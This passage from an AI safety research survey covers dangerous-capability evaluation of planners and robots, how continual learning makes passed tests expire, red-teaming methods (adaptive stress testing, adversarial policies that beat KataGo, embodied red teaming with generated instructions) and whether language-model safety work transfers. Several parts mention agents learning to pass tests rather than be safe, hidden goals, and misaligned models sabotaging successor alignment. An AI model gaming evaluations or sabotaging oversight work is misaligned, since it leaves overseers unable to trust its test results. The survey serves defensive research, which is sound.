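| Stealing passwords | Copying files from standard places, but not spotting a password in an email |
| Moving between machines | Most of it, since this resembles finding a route on a map |
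| Working out how a program functions | Little, beyond trying inputs and recording what happens |
| Taking the data | Yes, if the evaluators specify which file counts |

The score would depend heavily on the menu the evaluators chose. If the menu contained the right attack for every machine, the planner would seem more capable than it would be on a real network. If it left out an attack the planner could have assembled from smaller actions, the planner would seem less capable.

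The order of the steps also matters, because a planner that couldn't get past the first step requiring reading would never reach the later ones, and its score wouldn't measure its ability on them. On Cooling Tower, which focuses on systems that control industrial equipment, the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network. AISI notes that this failure doesn't necessarily show that the model is weak at attacking industrial systems. Evaluators could avoid this problem by starting the planner at each of the nine milestones in turn.

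Evaluators can draw out a planner's best performance more easily in one respect, because they can replace its cost function with one that rewards stealing the data, and there is no refusal training to get around. But the planner may still fail without intermediate goals, just as V-JEPA 2-AC needed intermediate pictures to pick up and place an object. A policy trained by reinforcement learning would need retraining for the task, and evaluators would then be testing a different system.

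Tests built for language models can also miss dangerous skills that a planner has. A planner trained on a power plant's sensor readings might control the valves expertly but be unable to break into the office network. It could score zero on both of AISI's simulations and still be dangerous if someone connected it to the controls.

### Games without instructions

Evaluators can measure some abilities without giving any instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, presents a set of small games on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to discover both the rules and the aim. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The score for a level is

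S = (h/a)²,

up to a cap, where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the number a fairly efficient human player needed on a first attempt. An agent that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1%.

Systems without language did well in an early competition on these games. A small image-processing network trained by reinforcement learning won with a score of 12.58%. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, used an untrained program that mapped the screens it had seen and the actions that led from one to another. It solved a median of 30 of 52 levels, far more than the language-model agents of the time.

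Language models receive a short prompt telling them that they are playing a game and should win. The program around the model can also greatly affect its score. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without such a program and 97.1% with one built at Duke University, but on another game it scored 0% both ways. The score with the best available program matters most in a dangerous capability evaluation, because an attacker would use that program.

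The games are designed to require no outside knowledge, so a high score doesn't show whether an agent can find a flaw in a bank's software or grow a virus. The scoring also heavily penalises trial and error. The foundation stops a run at five times the typical human number of actions, and an agent that needs five times the human baseline scores only 4%. A danger test in this format should count eventual success, because a system that guesses a password on its thousandth try has still broken in. Its games should also behave like real networks, laboratories or machines.

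### When a passed test expires

Suppose an agent is at half the danger threshold when its developer releases it, and its ability doubles every four months in use. These numbers are invented. If A₀ is its ability at release, T the threshold and d the doubling time, then

A(t) = A₀ · 2^(t/d),

and the agent reaches the threshold after

t = d · log₂(T/A₀) = 4 · log₂ 2 = 4 months.

The evaluation was correct, but its result holds for only four months. An agent released at a quarter of the threshold would reach it in eight months, and one released at three quarters would reach it in about seven weeks.

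The doubling time comes from comparing successive models from developers. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend. A single agent learning on the job could improve much more slowly or much faster.

Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months. The agent in the example would be at 84% of the threshold after three months and 141% after six, so it could cross the threshold between reports.

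Even the four-month estimate is unsafe, because it assumes steady growth. Suppose an attack has nine stages, and the agent completes eight of them 95% of the time but the ninth only 5% of the time. If the stages are independent, the whole attack succeeds with a probability of

0.95⁸ × 0.05 ≈ 3%.

Then a customer asks the agent to repair a backup system, and the agent learns the missing skill while doing the repair. The attack now succeeds with a probability of 0.95⁹, or about 63%, although the agent's average score over the nine stages has risen only from 85% to 95%. A forecast based on that average would miss the jump in the attack's chance of success, which could come the day after the test.

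Copies of an agent may also learn at different speeds. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a copy of a coding system that helps a security researcher and becomes skilled with exploits as a side effect. If that copy's ability doubles every two months, it reaches the threshold after two months, even if most copies never do. Improvement in one field can carry over to another. For instance, including program code in a language model's pretraining data has improved its reasoning in ordinary language.

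### Testing the agent again

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider testing an agent after every update ideal, but infeasible for agents that update often and learn separately for each user. Ten attempts at The Last Ones can use a billion tokens, so testing a thousand copies this way every day could take a trillion tokens daily. Evaluators already have trouble keeping up with frozen models, partly because of computing costs, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

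Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing, before release, how an agent's abilities could change with use. Evaluators would run many copies of the agent through long periods of simulated use. The evaluators, simulated users or the agent itself would choose the experiences. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch off learning, test each copy's abilities and record the results. They would then train a monitor to predict an agent's later abilities from its current state and coming experiences.

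Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) raises the problem that an agent which learns from being tested may learn to pass tests rather than to be safe. Switching off learning during the tests also helps with this, but the evaluators must discard whatever the agent saved during the test as well.

The forecasts might fail if tiny differences in experience lead to very different abilities, or if the simulations miss the rare experiences that make an agent dangerous. A single run can show that an agent can become dangerous, but no number of safe runs can rule this out. Pacchiardi and colleagues present a research programme that they have not yet tested, so nobody knows how serious these obstacles are in practice.

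They also suggest limiting how much an agent may learn before the next test, and pausing or reversing its learning when forecasts become unreliable. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends a similar routine for robots. The developer gathers experience from robots in use, updates the model offline, tests it on new tasks, old tasks and safety limits, and releases the update only if it passes. This restores the inference in step 4, because each version is frozen while people use it. However, the model learns more slowly, and the routine suits one shared model better than thousands of personal copies.

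Oxford AIGI, a governance research group at Oxford, proposes that evaluators state how long their results should stay valid, and that developers retest an agent once it changes by more than a set amount. Choosing what to measure is difficult. In the nine-stage example, a limit on the average score would miss the dangerous lesson, but a limit on each stage would detect it. *Thomson* (2026), from a developer that continues training an existing model, calls for evaluations to establish both the final level of ability and what changed since the starting version.

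Agents that learn only through stored memory are easier to retest, since evaluators can copy the memory and compare how the agent performs with it and with a blank one. They can also inspect what the agent has saved. In *SkillLearnBench* (2026), a language model scores the reusable skills that agents write for themselves on six kinds of risk, such as leaking private data, using a scale from 1 to 5. But rating skills one at a time could miss an attack that combines several harmless-looking ones, so evaluators would still need to test the agent with all its skills.

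Evaluators could also measure learning speed directly by giving copies of an agent a fixed amount of practice on a simulated attack and testing them before and after. This would replace the borrowed doubling time with a measured one, at least for that kind of practice. The forum post *angles of attack for continual learning safety* warns that evaluating such abilities could help developers improve them.

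## How can planners and robots be red-teamed without prompts?

Testers can red-team an agent that uses no language by searching for opponents, objects or events that make it fail. They have used such searches to beat superhuman Go programs, steer simulated aircraft dangerously close together, and predict that a robot arm would touch a person's hand. These searches require a simulator and a definition of failure, and both are hard to supply for a robot that does open-ended work around people.

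### Searching a space of situations

In general, red-teaming is a search for the situation x, out of a set X, in which the agent does the most harm:

find the x in X that maximises H(π, x)

Here π is the agent's policy and H measures the harm it does in situation x. For a chat model, X is the set of possible prompts. For a robot arm, it might be all the ways of arranging objects on a table, and for a self-driving car, all the ways pedestrians might move. Robots that take spoken or written instructions are also open to prompt attacks. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) surveys these, along with attacks on the robots' software and networks.

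The simplest search is to try situations at random, but serious failures are usually too rare for that. Suppose a delivery robot knocks someone over once in 100,000 trips. The chance of seeing at least one accident in n trips is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ,

which reaches 95% at about 300,000 trips. At one minute per trip, a single robot would need 208 days without a break. To estimate the accident rate with a standard error of 10%, testers would need to see about 100 accidents, which takes some 10 million trips.

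Testers who know what causes the accidents can find them in far fewer trips. Suppose nearly all the accidents happen when a child runs out from behind a parked van. This occurs on one trip in 1,000, and the robot then hits the child one time in 100. In a simulator, testers can put the van and the child into every trip. About 300 trips then give a 95% chance of seeing an accident, and dividing the measured rate by 1,000 gives the rate on ordinary trips. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If the testers have never thought of the van, they need a guided search, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next ones.

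### Near-collisions in simulated air traffic

Adaptive stress testing is a guided search for the most likely way a system can fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They looked for the sequence of events x₁, x₂, … that solves

maximise ∏ₜ p(xₜ | sₜ), provided that the last state is a failure.

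The events are the manoeuvres pilots make when ACAS X has given them no instruction, and sₜ is the state of the simulation at second t. The probabilities p come from a statistical model of radar data on American air traffic. Likelihood matters because almost any system would fail if the other aircraft could do anything.

1. The simulator sets up an encounter between two aircraft.
2. A search program picks a random seed for each second of flight, and the seed determines what the pilots do.
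3. The program receives log p for each step, so unlikely manoeuvres cost it reward. At the end it gets a bonus for a failure. If there was no failure, it loses reward in proportion to how far apart the aircraft stayed.
4. It repeats this 2,000 times, returning more often to the openings that earned high rewards.

The distance in step 3 guides the search even before it finds a failure, because a miss by 600 feet scores better than a miss by two miles.

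Lee and colleagues counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. In one case, the aircraft swapped altitudes during the five seconds that a pilot took to respond, so the pilot told to climb was now climbing towards the other aircraft from below. With three aircraft, the search found failures in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of them, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and flew on at the same climb rate. The developers of ACAS X already knew about this problem and were working on it.

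The method needs only a simulator whose random seeds testers can set. The system under test can be any program, so testers could replace ACAS X with a world-model planner. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) applied the method to software that predicts an aircraft's path. It found more failures, and more likely ones, than the methods they compared it with.

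A variant of the method compares two systems. Lee and colleagues ran two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace, and rewarded the search for failures that occurred in only one of them. Starting from 2,700 encounters, they kept 27,000 flight paths. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of these. When they reversed the roles, TCAS alone failed in 39. The developer of an agent that keeps learning could compare its versions before and after an update in the same way, to look for dangers that the update introduced.

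### A pedestrian at a crossing

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a simple driving program by searching for collisions as it approached a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles an hour. At each step, the search chose six numbers per pedestrian: the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed, each in two directions. They compared tree search with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to cause collisions.

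The network found likelier collisions than tree search in all three scenarios. In the first, it needed 800,000 calls to the simulator, while a single run of tree search took about 4.9 million. Koren and colleagues considered 100 runs of tree search necessary for a reliable result, which brought its total to 491 million. In the second scenario, where the pedestrian was already walking into the car's path, a single run of tree search took only 18,500 calls. So the network's advantage in simulator calls depends on how hard the collision is to find.

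Two of the three scenarios taught the developers little, because the pedestrian turned and walked into the car, and no driver could have been expected to prevent that. The third exposed a real fault in the program, which ignored pedestrians until they had stepped off the kerb. Koren and colleagues had counted any collision as a failure, and they concluded that they should count only those the car was responsible for. That would require a formal model of blame.

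### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

In a game, the other player is part of the situation, so testers can search for an opponent instead of a scene. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched for opponents that could beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them.

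Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues instead trained an adversary, a separate network that started from random weights, in games against fixed copies of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which requires access to run that network but not to see its weights. It played early, weak versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones as it began to win.

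Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues then blocked such passes and trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. This adversary won 95.7% of games against the version with the block, even when KataGo took 4,096 search steps per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. Against the version without the block, it still won 72% of games when KataGo took ten million steps.

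The adversary loses to amateur Go players, and it beats KataGo only because it has found positions that KataGo misjudges. Human experts have learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended program. The first defence came from KataGo's developer, who had added hand-made positions showing the ring attack to the program's training games. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary and a defender against each other over nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network.

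| Defended program | Search steps per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with hand-made positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo with hand-made positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training, separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
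| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked against attacks that the programs had seen in training. KataGo trained on the hand-made positions never lost to the original adversary, and the nine-round defender lost only a few per cent of games to earlier adversaries. But both lost again to attacks using slightly different rings, which look much the same to a person. Training the separate adversary in the table took less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender, although its attack failed when the defender searched further.

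The weakness remained when a transformer replaced the convolutional network, so it isn't specific to one architecture. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes it, because the program only plays against an opponent with the same blind spots. A robot or planner that learns mainly from its own experience might develop blind spots in a similar way, and good average performance wouldn't reveal them.

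In all these attacks, the adversary trains against a victim that is assumed to stay fixed. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that updates itself during an attack might be harder to exploit. An agent that keeps learning could gain this advantage, but a test of last month's version would also be weaker evidence about the current one.

An adversary usually settles on one winning trick, which can hide other weaknesses. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) instead collects many different failures. It varies the positions of the players and the ball in a simulated football match to find positions where weaker teams do better than TiZero, a highly trained agent. In some of these positions, TiZero misjudged the offside rule, played badly close to the opponent's goal, or scored own goals.

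### Environments that get harder as the agent learns

Testers can also let a program design the environment while the agent trains in it, a method called unsupervised environment design. The search space is the set of free parameters, such as the position of every wall in a maze. A program rewarded for making the agent fail would simply build mazes with no way out. PAIRED, the method presented in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), avoids this by training a second agent, the antagonist, and rewarding the designer for

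regret = (antagonist's score) − (agent's score).

The agent and the antagonist both score 0 in a maze without an exit and 1 in an empty room, so the regret is zero in each case. A maze that the antagonist solves 90% of the time and the agent solves 20% of the time has a regret of 0.7. The designer therefore looks for mazes that are hard but solvable, and the agent trains on them.

In practice the designer can get stuck. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports that PAIRED, when allowed 25 blocks per maze, drifted towards using very few. An improved version that also makes small edits to existing mazes solved an unfamiliar test maze, Labyrinth, in 51% of attempts, compared with 73% for a rival method, ACCEL. These are averages over five training runs, with standard errors of 28 and 18 percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance.

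Regret also misses any failure that both agents share. If neither the agent nor the antagonist has learned to look behind the parked van, the accident adds nothing to the regret, so the designer isn't rewarded for building that street. The agents also have to try out each new environment, which takes compute. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) reduces the number of trials by training the designer partly on synthetic data.

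### Ordinary instructions that robots fail to follow

Vision-language-action models have an instruction as well as a scene, and testers can vary both. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, searched for ordinary instructions that a robot should be able to follow but doesn't. Their search works as follows:

1. GPT-4o sees a picture of the scene and a short name for the task, such as "turn off light", and writes ten instructions for it.
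2. It does this five times, and the program keeps the most varied set.
3. A simulated robot attempts each instruction.
4. The instructions that failed go into GPT-4o's next prompt as examples, so that it writes more like them.

On CALVIN, a set of simulated tasks, the success rate of a robot model called 3D-Diffuser fell from 90% with the benchmark's own instructions to 53% with the generated ones. On RLBench, another simulated set, it fell from 79% to 3%, probably because RLBench's training instructions come from templates and the model had never seen normal variety in wording. A second model, GR-1, which wasn't used in the search, also failed on many of the instructions that 3D-Diffuser had failed on.

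These tests mostly measured whether the robot completed its task, so a failure might mean only that a drawer stayed shut. The method also needs a text interface, but for a planner that takes its goals as pictures, testers could vary the goal picture, for instance by photographing the same tidy table in evening light.

Testers can edit a robot's camera images instead of physically changing the scene. The method in *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) edits the robot's first image and uses an anomaly detector to predict whether the policy will still work. This takes little effort, but it covers only the start of the episode and can't show what the robot would do next.

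### Dangerous scenes in a video model

A video world model can generate the rest of the episode. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 on recordings of a two-armed robot. The model takes the current camera pictures and a series of arm positions, and generates the pictures that should follow. A robot policy can then act inside the generated video. The policy uses the pictures to choose the next second of movement, and Veo generates the result.

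To look for dangers, the team first had a language model select scenes with a hazard, such as a knife or a nearby hand, where determining what was safe required both the picture and the instruction. An image editor added the hazard to a real photograph of the robot's table, and a second version of Veo filled in the views from the other three cameras. The policy then ran for eight seconds, and people judged the video.

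When the simulated robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!", it reached for the block and touched a person's hand. When it was told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors lying on the keyboard, which could have broken the screen. The team then set up both scenes with real props, and the real robot did the same things.

The evidence for the simulator's general accuracy comes from more than 1,600 real trials with eight versions of the policy. The simulator ranked the versions correctly by success rate. It also predicted which changes to a scene would matter most, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates for the best policy. A new background lowered success more than a toy placed on the table, and an unfamiliar object to pick up lowered it the most. One reason, seen in the videos, was that the robot went for a banana it knew from training when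 asked for a pink brush. The predicted success rates were consistently lower than the real ones, so the simulator is better at comparing policies than at estimating how often one will fail.

There is less evidence on safety than on success rates. Choromanski and colleagues give examples of predicted dangers that proved real, but do not report how many predictions were false alarms or how many real dangers the simulator missed.

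Testers could use the same approach on a planner such as V-JEPA 2-AC, but they should not simulate the scene with the planner's own world model. If that model fails to predict that a movement will tip over a glass, the planner will choose the movement and the test will show the glass staying upright. With a separate simulator, testers could search for scenes in which the planner's predictions differ most from what happens in the simulator.

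### Proofs and safety filters

Searching for failures can't prove that a system is safe. When Lee and colleagues found no near-collision in an encounter, they couldn't tell whether none was possible or the search had missed it. Formal verification can settle this. Engineers write a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, state a property such as "the aircraft never come within 500 feet", and have a program check every possible course of events or construct a proof. Lee and colleagues explain that this becomes very hard when the system has many possible states, so engineers often verify a simplified model or only part of the system. A proof about a simplified model may not hold for the real system.

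A safety filter works while the agent is running. It checks each action before the motors carry it out and replaces any action that could lead to an accident. Consider the warehouse robot that drives past a worker at 1.5 metres per second. Its filter might allow an action only if the robot could still stop in time afterwards:

0.2v + v²/(2b) < d

Here v is the speed, b the braking power, d the distance to the nearest obstacle, and 0.2 seconds the delay before the brakes act. With b at 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 1.43 metres to stop, so the filter brakes before an obstacle gets closer than that. The filter doesn't depend on how the agent chose the action, so it works equally well for a planner, a vision-language-action model or an agent whose weights have recently changed.

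The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are right. On a wet floor that halves the braking power, the robot needs 2.55 metres to stop and hits the obstacle. It can also hit a worker whom its sensors don't detect, or one who steps towards it, because the formula assumes that obstacles stay still. Engineers can allow for slippery floors and walking workers by making the robot keep a larger distance, but a robot that allows for every hazard can't move in a busy warehouse.

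| Method | What a good result establishes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 random trials without a failure | With 95% confidence, fewer than one failure in 100,000 trials | The trials resemble real use |
| Guided search that finds no failure | This search found none | The simulator and the search method |
| Formal verification | The mathematical model never breaks the stated rule | The model matches the real system and its surroundings |
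| Safety filter | The agent takes no action that breaks the rule | Correct sensors and a correct prediction of what the action leads to |

LeCun's guardrails resemble a safety filter, but they rely on the predictions of the planner's own world model. A separate filter can use a much simpler model, such as the braking formula, which engineers can check by hand and test on the real floor. Testers can also use a guided search to look for the most likely conditions in which the filter's assumptions fail.

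### Simulator errors, long histories and undefined harm

A search for the worst outcome also finds the simulator's worst mistakes. In one of Veo's videos, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Testers can rule out such false alarms by repeating the scene with real props, but they have no comparable check for dangers the simulator never shows. Veo has the most trouble with contact between objects, especially small ones, and many household accidents begin with such contact.

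Real trials are slow and can hurt someone. If each of the 1,600 trials took five minutes, including putting the objects back, they occupied a robot for 133 hours. A developer who updated the policy daily couldn't repeat them for each update.

Most of these searches also cover very short periods. The Veo episodes last eight seconds and the aircraft encounters last at most 50 seconds. The customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues simulated failed only after 60 rounds. A search would have to explore the order in which such an agent meets its customers, and the number of possible orders grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Testers could save copies of an agent at intervals during real use and start a short search from each copy. This would find failures within a few steps of a state the agent has already reached, but not those that emerge only after another month of unusual experience.

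Every method here also needs someone to define failure. Aviation has a definition measured in feet, but nobody has agreed on one for household robots. A simple rule against touching people's hands would catch the robot that grabbed the red block, but it would also forbid handing someone a cup. *RedPhys* (2026), a red-teaming platform for seven kinds of physical task, sorts failures by the type of error, such as bad spatial reasoning or bad planning. This helps developers repair a model, but it doesn't show how serious the harm is, since the same spatial error can spill some water or push a pan of hot oil off the stove. Choromanski and colleagues relied on people to judge their videos and plan to hand that work to vision-language models. Testing a robot that uses no language would then again depend on a language model, this time to judge what counts as harm.

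## Do researchers expect language-model safety work to carry over?

Some researchers expect most safety work on language models to carry over to other kinds of AI, while others expect little of it to. They disagree partly because they have different AIs in mind, but some disagree even about the same hypothetical system. The evidence so far suggests researchers could repeat many of their experiments on a new kind of AI, but couldn't assume the results would be the same.

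### Which AI each side expects

Steven Byrnes expects the most powerful future systems to be actor-critic agents, which choose actions with the help of a critic that predicts reward. He thinks they will have more in common with MuZero than with language models.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), instead assumes that the current paradigm will remain the main route to more capable AI. It defines that paradigm broadly, as learning and search that use growing amounts of computing power and data and improving algorithms. Its examples include language models and the Go program AlphaGo. MuZero descends from AlphaGo, so an agent like it would belong to the current paradigm under DeepMind's definition but to a new one under Byrnes's.

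Shah and colleagues argue that the current paradigm has a head start in expertise and investment, that continued progress leaves little reason to fund alternatives, and that no alternative is close to mature. Since they wrote this, AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have each raised more than a billion dollars for alternatives. That weakens the argument about funding, though it doesn't show that the alternatives work. If the forecast is wrong because progress stalls, Shah and colleagues see less need for protection against severe harm. If it is wrong because a new paradigm takes over, they say many of their plans will no longer be appropriate and DeepMind will have to rethink its approach.

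The plan also postpones the problem of goal drift, in which an AI learns so much while running that its goals change and its safety training no longer applies. Shah and colleagues considered current models too weak at learning new skills on the spot for this to happen soon, and cited the ARC-AGI puzzles, which were easy for people and hard for AI. The ARC Prize Foundation has since reported, in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI. Solving these puzzles is very different from revising one's goals, but Shah and colleagues wanted developers to watch for improvement in learning new skills as a warning sign. They also argued that present architectures limit how many steps a model can reason in sequence, which a new architecture might change.

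Scott Alexander tries to estimate when a new paradigm might come. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. The figures he gives fit the formula

P(no successor for another x years) = T/(T + x).

This estimate gives a technique a 50% chance of having a successor within a period equal to its current age, and a 25% chance within a third of that period. The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 25%. If modern deep learning is dated to 2010, there is a 25% chance of an advance as important as that within about five years.

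The result depends heavily on what counts as a paradigm. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes chain of thought in 2024, which would give a 25% chance within eight months, and the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, which would give the same chance within about 20 years. His point about speed depends less on the formula. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and laboratories now have the computers to scale a new design quickly, so safety researchers might have little time to study it while it is still small.

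### Repeating the experiments

The direct argument for transfer is that much safety research consists of experiments, which researchers can repeat on another system. It assumes that the new AI is at least as capable as today's language models but not far more capable than people, and that its developers can train it to do specific things.

The view above is too optimistic in implying that purely behavioural tests should run on any AI without changes. An AI without language couldn't attempt AISI's simulated attack on a company unless evaluators replaced the written instructions and tools.

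The argument also covers sparse decomposition, the approach behind sparse autoencoders. A general-purpose AI needs only a small part of its knowledge for any one task, so only a few components should be active at a time, whatever the architecture, and a few are easier to study than thousands. Sparse autoencoders have found usable features in recurrent and diffusion language models, but they worked less well on robot models. Theory gives less reason to expect steering vectors to transfer, although steering worked on Mamba.

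Researchers also build deliberately misaligned models to test their methods. In one exercise, a team trains a model with a hidden goal, and other teams try to find the goal. The same exercise could work on a warehouse robot. One team would reward the robot's policy for delivering boxes and also, secretly, for driving past a certain camera. A second team would get the network and some recordings, and look for the extra goal. This could show which methods work on this kind of system, even if they differ from the ones that work on language models.

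Even supporters of this argument make exceptions. Research on reading chains of thought doesn't apply to an AI that has none. Training a model to confess its misbehaviour at the end of a conversation might transfer, but only to systems that can communicate. A more general worry is that another AI might generalise differently from its training. A questionnaire that reliably detects flattery in language models might predict nothing about that AI's behaviour. A goal that researchers planted might also look quite different inside the network from one that arose by accident, so a method that finds planted goals could miss accidental ones.

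### Do different AIs form similar representations?

A more ambitious hope is to translate an unfamiliar AI's activations into those of a language model, and from there into English. This could work if AIs that learn about the same world represent it in similar ways. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AIs' representations become more similar as the AIs become more capable, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

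Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the evidence for the hypothesis came from how researchers measured similarity. One common score, CKA, compares the whole pattern of similarities among a set of inputs in two networks. It rises when the networks use more numbers per input, even if they have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 24-layer network with a 32-layer one gives 768 chances of a high score by luck, and larger models usually have more layers and so more chances.

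To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that each picture was paired with the wrong text. They repeated this many times and took τ, roughly the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. The corrected score is

s_corrected = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

If two networks score 0.60 but shuffled pairs often reach 0.50, the corrected score is 0.20. When the researchers report the best match between layers, they also take the best match in each shuffle.

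They tested 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 images with matching text. Before the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86. Afterwards it was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in CKA with model size. A second score counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, which would be about 1% by chance. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. The networks increasingly agreed on which inputs are close together, but not on how close they are. Large video models showed the same trend.

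*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the contrast between the two kinds of score is hard to interpret because they compare different things and are on different scales. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious and calls for tests of how a system uses its representations in a task. Bush and colleagues ran such a test when they edited the Sokoban agent's plan and saw its moves change.

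Shared neighbours would still help researchers label a planner's states. If the planner's state in a warehouse lies close to its states in 20 other scenes, and people have described most of those scenes as "a person near the robot", that description is a plausible label for the new state. But a linear probe detects a concept along a particular direction, and two networks can give every input the same neighbours while arranging the inputs differently overall. Researchers would therefore need to train a new probe on labelled examples from the planner.

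Translating vectors works well between some text models. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, which learns to translate between text encoders (networks that turn a passage into a vector) without examples of the same passage encoded by both. An adapter for each encoder and a shared translator bring both sets of vectors into a common space. In one test, the translated vector was closest to the correct passage out of 8,192 in 99% of cases. Its average cosine similarity to the correct vector was 0.80, where 1 means the same direction. A standard matching method reached 0.70, but its vectors were almost never closest to the correct passage, so a fairly high similarity doesn't prove a translation is right.

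Both encoders in that test had learned from text, and the test passages came from the same collection as the training passages. Translating the representations of a planner trained only on video would be a very different task. Pictures and captions also describe things that people can see, and none of these experiments tested whether two networks have similar representations of a plan to disable a sensor, which is the similarity a safety monitor would most depend on.

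### "AI is easy to control"

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made a broader case for optimism in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They point out that parents and teachers can't read or edit a child's brain, yet most children grow up reasonably kind. Developers have much more power over an AI. They can inspect and change every weight, choose everything it sees, and repeat an experiment thousands of times, resetting its memory each time. Pope and Belrose argue that if an AI secretly planned to kill people, training would tend to remove the plan, because the part of the network that held it could do something more useful. Each generation of controllable AI could then help control the next.

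Byrnes finds much of this plausible for AI trained like today's language models. He objects that the argument doesn't apply to the agents he expects. Choosing what an agent sees gives less control if it can make discoveries by thinking. If the agent learns all the time, reading the morning newspaper is enough to make it a different agent from the one in yesterday's experiment. People can also keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and their brains don't delete it. Byrnes's tentative explanation is that actor-critic agents adjust their desires by temporal-difference learning, which he considers a cruder tool than ordinary training of a network. In its simplest form, this updates the critic's value V for a situation s by

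V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + V(s′) − V(s)],

where r is the reward received, s′ the situation that follows and η the size of the step. The rule corrects predictions that turn out wrong. If the agent never acts on a desire, no reward arrives to show that it was a bad one.

Belrose denies that their argument depends on language models. She thinks it holds for any AI whose developers train the weights directly, which would probably include Byrnes's agents. The developers could interrupt an agent's reasoning, return the agent to an earlier state, and let it keep learning during experiments. If continual learning makes an agent unstable, she argues, it should damage the agent's abilities as well as its alignment.

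Some later evidence goes against the last point. In the SEABench experiments, assistants that updated themselves completed more tasks than unchanged copies but also failed more safety tests. Letting agents learn during experiments is close to what Pacchiardi and colleagues propose, but their proposal is still untested.

The experiments on simulated robots and Sokoban give some support to Ryan Greenblatt's view, in his reply to *Foom & Doom 2*, that preference fine-tuning and interpretability would carry over to agents like MuZero. But the agents in those experiments were small and lacked the human-like starting point that language models have.

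### Help from aligned language models

Even if no method carries over, language models might help build their successors safely. They could run experiments, write tests and check the new system's behaviour. But a misaligned model might sabotage the work or shape the successor to its own goals. Even a model with the right goals would have to work hard on problems where people can't easily check the answer, and report its failures.

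Shah and colleagues call this process bootstrapping. They think it requires aligned models, because a model that is only prevented from doing severe harm has no reason to do its best at aligning the next one. They also expect AI to speed up capabilities and safety research at roughly similar rates at first, since both need the same programming and data work, though it might favour capabilities in the longer run.

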